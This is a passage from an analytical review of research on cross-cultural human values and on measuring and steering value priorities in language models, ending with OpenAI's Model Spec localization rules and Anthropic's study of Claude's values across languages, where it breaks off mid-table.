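Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, since the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for social status, but a small majority, 53.1%, preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

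The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine players, who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. Players most often set the sliders for sex, fitness and social status to the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, although their choices in the game had favoured high-status characters. For age, they more often favoured the young. But each slider started at the preference the program had inferred from the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where players left it.

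Both methods therefore support equal treatment by sex and social status, and their results differ mainly on age. Players who ignore age spare the young and the old equally often on average, so they add nothing to the gap between how often each group is spared. If such players had made 80% of the choices, the gap could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else always spared the young. The actual gap was 0.49, so players who took age into account must have made at least 49% of the choices. Either the players differed from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people favour the young in particular cases but reject a rule that does so. In the second case, a developer who learned weights only from choices would miss that rejection.

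### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Online studies leave out most small and traditional societies. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) instead used ethnographies, the detailed accounts that anthropologists write after living in a society. It tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

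The study covered a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each had at least 1,200 pages of ethnography and had been studied by an anthropologist who stayed more than a year and knew the language. Searches for material on ethics and norms found 3,460 paragraphs. Two authors read them all and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Before discussing their differences, the readers agreed on 87% of these decisions. Agreement beyond chance was good for property but poor for dividing resources, because the third reader had also counted general sharing as dividing resources.

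The final coding contained 962 moral judgments of the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

Some of this agreement comes from the method, which counted a paragraph as positive if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", terms that already imply approval. The theory can also explain exceptions, because people may condemn one form of cooperation when it interferes with a more important one. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what evidence could disprove the theory. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for societies that rejected these behaviours and found none.

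The strength of that answer depends on the number of societies with evidence. If the sample is random and *n* societies show no exception, the largest share of exceptions that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 5% for property, with 54 societies, and about 28% for dividing resources, with only nine. The case for calling fairness universal is therefore much weaker than the total of 961 to 1 suggests.

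Bloom also objected that people moralise many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues think cooperation can explain many of these cases too, though they agree this remains to be tested. Researchers still use competing lists of moral domains. *Separate and unequal* (2026) describes both the cooperation theory and a list of six domains that includes purity. As with Schwartz's values, there is stronger evidence that everyone recognises the items on a list than that the list is complete.

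### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 196 more societies in the same archive. They listed words associated with each of the seven behaviours and counted them by computer in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. They then used the earlier hand coding to estimate which paragraphs contained each moral value. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found a given value.

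| Behaviour | By hand, 60 societies | By computer, the same 60 | By computer, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocating | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Being brave | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deferring to superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Dividing resources fairly | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The row for bravery isn't fully comparable, because the computer's word list also covered generosity. The computer also overcounted more generally. For family, it correctly identified 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human readers had coded, but it flagged 469 others, so only 19% of the paragraphs it flagged were right. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overcounting but argue that it should be about the same in both sets of societies. On that basis, the 196 societies look broadly similar to the original 60, but there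 is no reliable figure for either set. Word counts also show only that a subject comes up, which is weaker evidence than a reader's judgment that people approve of it.

One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting or idealize brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes are healers. Another reported that Pashtun villagers admire daring thefts by young men and encourage children to steal. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between moral values, with courage outweighing property among the Pashtun. This interpretation fits the !Kung less well, because they seem to give aggressive bravery little value at all.

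### Agreeing on what counts and agreeing on trade-offs

Curry and colleagues could record whether a society approved of a behaviour, but not how strongly it approved or how people resolved conflicts between the seven. They had the impression that societies ranked the seven differently, with some putting family before the group and others doing the reverse. Counting how often each behaviour appears in the ethnographies can't replace a ranking, because societies with longer descriptions also tended to have more of the seven on record.

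The philosopher David Wong, who also commented on the study, gives an example from China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both could agree that family loyalty and public justice are good, so both would give the two values weights above zero in the formula. But if Confucius gave loyalty 0.7 and justice 0.3, and Xunzi did the reverse, they would give the son opposite advice. Agreeing that both values count guarantees the same advice only when one option is at least as good on both values and better on one, and people rarely need advice in such cases.

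There is some evidence of agreement on rankings too. Curry and colleagues cite an older survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general consensus on the ranking of antisocial offences. The trolley dilemmas provide stronger evidence, because participants had to accept some harm whichever option they chose, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. But in Footbridge, the hardest of the three dilemmas, participants were split almost evenly on average, and the results varied strongly between countries. A developer could use the ethnographies to help decide which considerations belong at the shared level, but would need other evidence to decide how to weight them.

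## Language models: whether they share the human structure, and what happens when weights are moved

In a two-level design, a language model has to apply the findings about people from the surveys and ethnographies. It estimates how far each answer serves each value and writes answers to suit a given set of weights. If a model links values in ways that people don't, its answers will be skewed for every user, even if the weights are accurate.

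Researchers have looked for links between values in language models by giving them the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Models reproduce the human pattern well when a prompt tells them what sort of person to answer as, but badly otherwise. Developers can also strengthen or weaken a single value in a model, though this doesn't always work and may change other values too.

### Five ways of asking a model

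Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-portrait questionnaire to six models. Each model received all the portraits at once, so that its answers formed a single profile. It completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts.

The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as a person with a random age, gender, job and hobby; a character the model had invented; someone with a given title and surname; or a person committed to a stated goal, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Rozen and colleagues call this goal a value anchor. They took the anchors from a different questionnaire, so the prompt didn't repeat the portraits.

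They then drew a map of the 19 values for each model and prompt, rotated it onto the human map from the 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances between matching points. A perfect match scores 0. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in the models' answers.

| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic details | Invented character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
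| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Models reproduced the average human ranking of values much more easily than the relations between values. For many combinations of model and prompt, their ranking correlated with the human one at more than 0.8, usually with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A model can therefore have the right default priorities and still get those relations wrong.

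The basic prompt was bound to do poorly, because correlations can only be measured across respondents who differ, and 300 runs of one prompt differ only by chance. Rozen and colleagues found that these runs either hardly varied or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value, and concluded that a model is not like an individual with one coherent set of priorities.

Anchoring works because naming one value changes the ratings of all the others. The model rates the anchored value highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values on the far side of the circle lowest. Averaged over the anchors, the ratings follow roughly the same wave as the cosine formula. Such a wave produces a circle almost automatically. Suppose that a persona with direction φ rates each value *v* at cos(θᵥ − φ), and that the personas' directions are spread evenly. The correlation between two values *v*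 and *w* is then

r = cos(θᵥ − θ_w),

which is 0.71 for values 45° apart, 0 for values at right angles and −1 for opposites. The wave comes from the model, but the even spread comes from the researchers, who supplied anchors from all around the circle.

This result matters for the design because a system that fills in a user's missing weights must also infer a whole profile from one or two known priorities. It is weaker evidence about any particular country, because the human map pools all 49 groups and neighbouring values relate differently in richer and poorer countries. A model that reproduces the pooled map could still guess wrongly about users in Slovakia. Some of the match may also come from published accounts of Schwartz's theory, which are probably in the models' training text and would help least where the theory fits people badly.

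### Simulated populations

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) extended the method to seven other models and the ten basic values. They prompted each model to imagine being a person who, for example, greatly values power, and added a sentence on what that involves. They gave each version of each model a 40-portrait questionnaire 100 times and combined the answers into simulated populations.

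Similarity to the human map is 1 minus the misfit, so a perfect match scores 1. The models' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. Neither size nor general ability consistently predicted a model's score. For example, Mixtral, an older model, averaged 0.87, while the much larger Qwen3-235B averaged 0.82.

The mix of personas made some difference. A population with equal numbers of all ten averaged 0.79. The best mix, at 0.83, followed the proportions Witte and colleagues found among Europeans. Up to 53% of people in those data have no single dominant value, and Yehudai and colleagues represented them with answers the model gave without any value prompt. This suggests a modest use for a model's default behaviour, as a starting point for users with no dominant value.

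### A sorting task with a much weaker match

People and models can both rate everything as important. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by fixing how many of its 140 moral statements went in each of nine columns, ordered from lowest to highest priority. The top column held only eight. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements into the columns. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program divided each ranking into the nine columns.

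Zheng and colleagues found three shared viewpoints in the human sorts and named them empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Each statement's scores in the three viewpoints are its coordinates on a three-dimensional map. They built a similar map for each model from the differences between its ten rankings and compared it with the human map.

The best match with the human positions was 0.37, for GPT-5.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best match with the human distances was 0.18, for DeepSeek-V3. Several models scored close to zero on both. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so there were no differences to build a map from. Newer models were not reliably closer to people. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the human positions better than GPT-5.2 at both temperatures.

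These scores are weak evidence against the earlier studies because the comparison has the same weakness as the basic prompt. The human map reflects disagreements between 35 people, whereas each model's map reflects random variation between runs of one prompt. Nobody told the models to sort as different people, so a low score shows only that a model's random variation doesn't resemble human disagreement. There was little reason to expect that it would.

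Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the closest of the three human viewpoints. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, far below the 0.8 that Rozen and colleagues found for questionnaires. Averaging over many statements about the same value hides errors that show up when 140 statements are ranked separately. The rankings also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reworded it for GPT-5.1, the model's new average ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. If a developer took default weights from such a ranking, they would partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

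### Whether models need their own list of values

Schwartz derived his values from human needs, but a language model has no body to protect or group to belong to. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, therefore built a list of values by extracting those expressed in large collections of model output and removing duplicates. They then scored 33 models on these values, using 21 prompts that each gave the model a different profile, and looked for values whose scores rose and fell together.

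The result was five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The first four resemble Schwartz's higher-order values, and risk-taking correlates negatively with rule-following (r = −0.55), much as openness opposes conservation in Schwartz's model. Rationality, which covers objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence, has no obvious place on Schwartz's circle of human values.

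Ye and colleagues tested how well three value systems could predict which of two models was safer on a standard set of dangerous requests. Predictions based on their own five factors were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four higher-order values, 74% for his ten basic values, and the 50% expected from guessing. The margins of error were between 9 and 16 percentage points, so the ranking of the three systems is uncertain. Models trained towards a profile of the five factors were slightly less harmful than models trained with Schwartz's values, and about equally helpful.

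The new system fitted the data better than Schwartz's on most measures, but still not well. Its comparative fit index was 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and 0.23 for his ten values. Schwartz and Cieciuch required at least 0.90 for data from people. The comparison also favours the new system, because the individual values came from model output and a program then assigned them to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

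In a two-level design, the choice of value list depends on whom the values describe. The weights describe users' priorities, so a list of human values suits them. The five factors may be better for checking how a set of weights affects the model. In the safety test, risk-taking and self-competence were associated with less safe models. A user who puts openness and self-enhancement first might push an assistant toward those traits, which is a practical reason to apply the fixed limits before the weights.

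### Recognising the value in a text

The estimates s(v, a) depend on the simpler ability to tell which value a text expresses. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this ability on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value. Twenty models chose the right value 68% of the time, and the best model did so 86% of the time. The right value was among the twenty models' top three choices 89% of the time. Two people independently labelled the same texts and agreed on 62% of them, so many of the texts were ambiguous. The test was probably easier for models than ordinary text would be, because the researchers kept only texts on which two other models had agreed.

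When the models mislabelled a text, they chose a neighbouring value on the circle 51% of the time, twice the rate that each model's general labelling habits would produce, and an opposite value only 6% of the time. Many of these mistakes are harmless in a system with four weights. For example, models labelled 30% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but both values belong to self-transcendence, so they share a weight.

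Other errors cross the boundary between groups of values. For example, some models read protective actions as attempts to dominate, and so mistake security for power. Across all the texts, the models underestimated conservation by 3 percentage points and self-transcendence by nearly 2, and almost all of the difference went to openness. A system with that bias would slightly overestimate openness in every answer, and changing the users' weights would not reveal the error.

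### VISA: changing the values and keeping the facts

Training a model on new material can change its values by accident. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics, medicine and law, and the values in their answers shifted even though the material wasn't about values. Their system avoids this by leaving the main model unchanged and having a second, smaller model rewrite its answers.

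Suppose the main model has answered a question and the user asks for a version that leans more towards conservation. VISA's translator turns the request into a list of changes, one for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as +0.5 for security. Its detector rates the original answer on the same values, from −1 to 1. VISA adds the two lists and limits each sum to that scale. If the original answer scored 0.1 on security, the target is 0.6, and if it scored 0.8, the target is 1. The rewriter then produces the new answer from the question, the original answer and the targets.

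To train the rewriter, Chen and colleagues had it write several versions of each answer and reinforced the versions that scored above the group's average. The score was

R = [cos(p, t) + 1] + C.

Here *p* is the profile that the detector finds in the new answer and *t* is the target profile. Their cosine is 1 when the two profiles have the same proportions. *C* measures whether the old and new answers imply each other, so it falls if the rewriter invents or omits a fact.

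They compared the rewriter with larger models that received the same task as a prompt.

| System | Consistency with the original | Match with the target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| The same model trained as VISA's rewriter | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

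VISA preserved the original content best. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the target profile but changed more of the content, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than VISA on both measures. In one example, GPT-4o turned advice on setting priorities at work into a text about collective well-being and sustainable practices. Training mainly improved the rewriter's consistency, since its match with the target rose by only about 0.03.

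The cosine in the scoring rule does not measure strength, so a target of 0.2 for security and 0.4 for tradition earns the same reward as one of 0.4 and 0.8. VISA can learn which values to stress but gets little guidance on how strongly to stress them. The consistency term also discourages changes to the advice itself. In the example of the job abroad, a user who puts conservation first should be advised to stay where another is advised to go, but changing "go" to "stay" contradicts the original and would score badly on *C*. VISA is therefore better suited to explaining the same recommendation in terms that matter to the user than to reaching a different one.

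Chen and colleagues also used the rewriter to limit accidental shifts in a model's values during training. They rewrote mathematical training material in various value profiles and searched for those that improved the model's mathematics while keeping its values steady. For an eight-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift by 43% compared with ordinary training. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 52.2% to 57.6%, compared with 57.7% after ordinary training.

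### The Value Alignment Tax

Because VISA's target has ten separate numbers, a developer can ask for more security and leave the other nine values alone. Whether a model can change so selectively is the subject of Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*. They use the phrase for the tendency of other values to move when a developer pushes one. (Chen and colleagues use it for the conflict between a model's knowledge and its values.)

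Chen and Shen had a model write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work, religion and the family. The countries were Australia, Canada, Egypt, France, Germany, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one American scene, a stay-at-home father makes pancakes while his wife hurries to leave for work. For each scene, the model also wrote two actions for each of the 56 values in Schwartz's older survey, one that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. People familiar with the countries checked 54 examples. They found the scenes realistic but rated them only 3.2 out of 5 for local detail and 3.0 for neutrality.

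Four models judged the actions before and after an intervention. The intervention was usually a prompt with two, four or eight examples of decisions that favoured or rejected one value. The gain is the average change in the target value's score, on a scale from −1 to 1. The side effect per unit of success is the average change in another value divided by the size of the gain. If security is the target and rises by 0.20 while tradition rises by 0.05, the side effect on tradition is 0.25.

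The tax itself measures whether values move together from case to case. Let R(u, w) be the correlation between the changes in values *u* and *w* across the test cases. The tax on one value and on the whole system of ten values are

VAT(u) = √(Σ R(u, w)²), summed over *w*

nVAT = √(Σ R(u, w)²) / √10, summed over all *u* and *w*.

With prompts, nVAT was between 0.09 and 0.15. These figures are too small to include each value's correlation of 1 with itself, so they must come from the other 90 correlations. If those all have the same size *r*, nVAT equals √90 × *r* / √10, or 3*r*, which puts the typical correlation at 0.03 to 0.05.

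Some of that may be noise. Squaring turns every chance correlation into a positive contribution, so even values that move independently produce a tax above zero. With 1,000 independent test cases, chance alone would give an nVAT of about 0.09. The test set had 9,002 items, but they came from only about 80 scenes, so they were far from independent.

The tax also depended little on how far the target value moved. Prompting DeepSeek towards security produced a gain of just 0.02 and an nVAT of 0.10, while prompting Gemini away from hedonism produced a gain of 0.83 and an nVAT of 0.13. If the tax depended mainly on the size of the move, it should have been much higher for Gemini. Chen and Shen stress that interventions with similar gains can have different taxes, which is true, but many of the differences are no bigger than the margin of error of 0.01 to 0.02.

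Some attempts to shift a model's values failed, which is a more immediate problem for the design. Prompts meant to reduce GPT-4o-mini's support for stimulation increased it. Two methods of further training meant to strengthen a small Qwen model's support for security both weakened it on average. Prompting or training a model to reflect a changed weight may therefore not work as intended, although changing the weight in a formula always has the intended effect on the score.

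### Whether the shifts follow the circle

Chen and Shen conclude that the tax follows the human circle, because the values with the highest tax, often conformity, tradition and security, tend to sit next to each other. But VAT(u) squares the correlations, which removes their sign, so two neighbours can both have a high tax without moving in the same direction. The paper also reports that strong correlations often linked values far apart on the circle. The theory predicts that these correlations are negative, so positive ones contradict it. The paper reports both signs but gives no count by distance.

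*Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people expressed in conversations and found that the correlations between values fell steadily with distance on the circle, from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites. The same calculation for the shifts in models would directly settle whether they follow this pattern. Until someone does it, developers shouldn't assume that strengthening one value in a model will strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposite.

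One of Chen and Shen's examples contradicts what the circle predicts. At a crowded health fair, a model first offered to guide families and look after their children. When prompted to suppress power, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage alone. Power is opposite benevolence and universalism on the circle, so suppressing it should have made helping more likely. Instead, the model seems to have treated helping as a form of control. Chen and Shen picked their examples for large changes, so we can't infer from this one how often such failures occur.

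### Shared features and personal weights

The failures above come from trying to change the model. Another approach keeps the model as it is and changes only how the system chooses between its answers, as the formula for a two-level design does. The most similar method in machine learning is a kind of reward model, a program that predicts how much a person will like an answer.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) divides such a program into two parts. A large part, the same for everyone, scores each answer on a set of features. A small part holds one weight per feature for each user. The predicted reward for user *u*, question *q* and answer *a* is

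R(u, q, a) = Σ w(i, u) × f(i, q, a), summed over all features *i*.

This is the same sum as S(a, u), with features in place of values. Developers train the shared part once, on plentiful data from many people. For a new user, they keep it fixed and fit only the weights, which takes far fewer examples because there are far fewer numbers to estimate.

The examples are a user's choices between answers, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights so that the chosen answers tend to score higher. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) speeds this up by selecting each new pair of answers based on what is still uncertain about the user's weights. In one experiment, it also generated a large pool of varied answers and picked the one that best suited the user. For some users, none of the features in its small set would improve on the ordinary answer.

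The features need not be values, let alone lie on a circle. Suppose that two features have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A developer could replace them with their sum and their difference, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and get exactly the same scores:

0.5(f₁ + f₂) + 0.1(f₁ − f₂) = 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂.

Since endless combinations predict people's choices equally well, training won't necessarily find the one that matches benevolence or security. *FaST* (2025) avoids some of this arbitrariness by first discovering a list of features, then using a fixed model to score each one, so it learns only the weights for each user. A developer could use Schwartz's values as the list.

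The number of choices a user must make depends on how many weights are free, so the circle would reduce it. For a rough estimate, suppose that a user picks the better answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1, that the two answers typically differ by about 0.4 on each value, and that most choices are close. The expected squared error, summed over all the weights, is then proportional to the number of free quantities divided by the number of choices. Four weights leave three free quantities, and a user would need to make about 75 choices to bring the typical error per weight down to 0.05. If the weights follow the cosine formula, only φ is free, and about 25 choices would be enough. The reduction is larger with 19 values.

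The formula doesn't help with users whose priorities don't fit the circle, because observing more of their choices won't correct it. For them, a system could start with a guess based on existing surveys and gradually replace it as they make choices. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts each World Values Survey respondent's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

Fitted weights can also be negative, unlike those in the formula for the two-level design. If one of the features measures honesty, a user who keeps choosing flattering falsehoods could end up with a negative weight on it, and the system would start to favor dishonest answers. This is another reason to apply the fixed limits first.

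### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

Much of the evidence on structure comes from questionnaires, but a model that describes a kind person in a questionnaire may not give kind advice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet connected a mismatch in structure with harmful decisions. Yao and colleagues found that the link is weak even for people in four Asian countries.

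Yehudai and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They gave their simulated populations five further tests, calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour, and compared these correlations with published ones for people. The match averaged 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity and 0.73 for everyday behaviour. It was only 0.45 for the choice of charitable causes and 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness, where the match for one small Llama model was slightly below zero.

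This is good evidence that a value prompt affects more than the model's answers to a values questionnaire. But most of the other tests were also questionnaires, in which the model reported what it would do. The charity game required choices, though the model had no money to lose. People also want to appear consistent when they report their values and behaviour, and models trained on human text may reproduce that consistency without acting on it in a long conversation.

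Ye and colleagues come closer to measuring behaviour, because they measured values in free text instead of asking for ratings. Even scores on Schwartz's ten values predicted which of two models was safer much more often than chance. However, they measured the values from answers to the same kind of dangerous requests that the safety scores covered. A model that refuses to help with a crime will score as both responsible and safe, so the values predict safety partly because both scores measure the same behaviour.

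How a system presents a user's values to the model also affects the results. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a person's main value with a completed questionnaire, the average match with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, but Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. Poole and Jahanbakhsh similarly found that showing a model a user's whole profile worked less well than naming the relevant values. A system that uses questionnaires should therefore give the model a short description of the scores instead of the completed questionnaire.

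Fitting weights to a user's choices avoids the questionnaire, but it also leaves a gap between what is measured and how the user behaves. A choice between two answers shows which one the user prefers to read. Someone deciding whether to leave ageing parents may prefer the more comforting answer, and the system would then record a taste for comfort as a value.

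## Two deployed assistants: OpenAI's country rules and Claude in 20 languages

Most of the adjustments described so far were made in experiments, but two assistants in everyday use, ChatGPT and Claude, already vary by country or language. OpenAI decided in advance what local versions of ChatGPT may change and published the rules. Anthropic did not set out to vary Claude's values by language, but found in 2026 that they do vary.

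### What OpenAI keeps the same everywhere

OpenAI uses "localization" to mean adapting its products to a country. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that few countries can develop a leading model themselves, and that governments have told OpenAI they want more than a translated product. OpenAI therefore chose a two-level design, with one global model and local adaptations.

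The shared level is the Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Its fixed limits are called red-line principles, and some of them apply to every use of the models, including versions made for governments. Nobody may use the models for severe harms such as torture, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also rules out targeted exclusion, manipulation and eroding civic participation, and commits to protecting people's privacy.

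Other red lines apply only when OpenAI serves consumers directly, as with ChatGPT. Consumers should have easy access to reliable safety information and be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI also promises that localization will never override any principle above the "guideline" level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This wording is from the October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest edition, of 29 October 2026, with an older one and found the red lines unchanged.

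The guideline level is the lowest of five levels of authority. Every principle in the Spec and every instruction to the model has a level, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who can override it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Mostly prohibitions, such as those on causing physical harm or breaking the law |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the product or on the user's age |
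| Developer | Companies that build on the model | Their instructions, and defaults for their products |
| User | Developers and users, by explicit instruction | Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even through context alone | Defaults such as tone and style |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the difference between the two lowest levels. The assistant can adapt its tone to the situation without being asked, but it should change its factual stance only when explicitly instructed to, so that people can see the change.

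### What a local version may change

A local version of ChatGPT may use the country's language and accents, adopt a different tone and follow a national curriculum, but it may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented".

The 2025 edition illustrates balance with a user's question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The recommended answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer that also says modern courts should probably replace them. A version for Afghanistan could presumably describe jirgas more warmly, but it would still have to mention the criticism.

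OpenAI makes an exception for legal restrictions. Where a country bans certain content, OpenAI will leave it out and say in each affected response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to mark any additions.

Omitting material can change the balance of facts, so the policy depends heavily on these notices. A user who learns that material about a royal family is missing for legal reasons can look elsewhere. But a government might also ban the notice, and the transparency principle has no exception for legal compliance. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its own principle or withdraw the product.

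In the 2025 edition, the section that tells models not to avoid controversial subjects is only a guideline, so the promise about localization doesn't cover it. Its example is the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which a model should describe as a massacre that China still censors. The objectivity rule ranks one level higher, and in consumer ChatGPT it bars third-party customization that leaves users unable to form informed opinions.

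### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's announced pilot is in Estonia, where it agreed to supply the government with ChatGPT Edu, a version for education systems. The local version incorporates Estonian curricula and teaching methods. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Shah (2026) writes in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that nearly 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades had free access to chatbots by June 2026. Officials considered a chatbot ban impractical and decided to redesign teaching instead, working with both OpenAI and Google.

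A school curriculum is a fairly easy test of the policy. It sets what students learn and in what order, but it seldom brings local opinion into conflict with the facts, except in subjects such as history.

A version for the United Arab Emirates would be harder. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes a plan for a chatbot that is fluent in the local Arabic dialect and may have content restrictions. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the country's national security adviser. Someone who worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hopes the chatbot will follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Amrani (2026) quotes the opening of the Semafor report, in which OpenAI officials describe the version as being for government use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* explains that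 the global ChatGPT would stay available and notify users when content breaks local rules.

In consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI's policy would forbid such a political line because it changes the balance of facts. That rule may not apply to a version for a government, because the Spec encourages but doesn't require organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer red lines. The red lines for all deployments would still apply, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a political line amounts to manipulation.

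OpenAI aimed for ten national or regional projects in the first phase of its programme for governments, but not every agreement with a country involves a local chatbot. In November 2026, it announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups, none of which requires a local version of ChatGPT.

### Rules and rights in place of a value structure

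OpenAI's shared level consists of prohibitions, duties towards users and rights such as privacy. None of these depend on the value circle, so OpenAI would have no reason to change the Spec if psychologists found that openness and conservation do not conflict.

The newest edition does organise the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. But these are standards for a model's conduct, whereas Schwartz's values are goals in people's lives. Mowshowitz points out that the five often conflict and that the Spec still handles this with principles and rules of action. The Spec has no numerical weights that a country could adjust.

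Kirk and colleagues would put national restrictions above the company's rules. OpenAI puts its own rules at the top, but one of them is to respect applicable law, so the same rule produces different behaviour where laws differ.

The local level also adjusts less to users' priorities than the formula for a two-level design would allow. When a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, a model that follows the 2025 edition describes the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, though it does take a side on fundamental human rights violations such as slavery. Two users who ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents would probably get similar, balanced answers, even if their value priorities are opposed.

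A balanced answer avoids the harm of weighting a user's values wrongly, since the system doesn't guess what matters to them. But not everyone will find it neutral. A person who regards care for parents as a duty may object to seeing it listed as just one consideration alongside salary and adventure. OpenAI similarly concedes that its principle may be controversial, because a model may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong.

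The October 2026 edition gives slightly more weight to local expectations. It adds a default of following relevant social norms, which OpenAI treats as part of acting with care. The model or its developer has to work out which norms are relevant, and members of the same community may disagree about that.

### How Anthropic measured Claude's values

Anthropic's shared level is a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants Claude to express, such as warmth, caution and honesty. The constitution doesn't specify how these values should vary between languages. *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports how they vary in practice.

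The study used 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task. The conversations covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 for each pairing. The researchers grouped 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's answers into 339 broader ones. A Claude-based tool then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation.

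The researchers then built four axes from values that tend to appear together. Each axis has a group of related values at either end.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages that lean towards each end |
|---|---|---|---|
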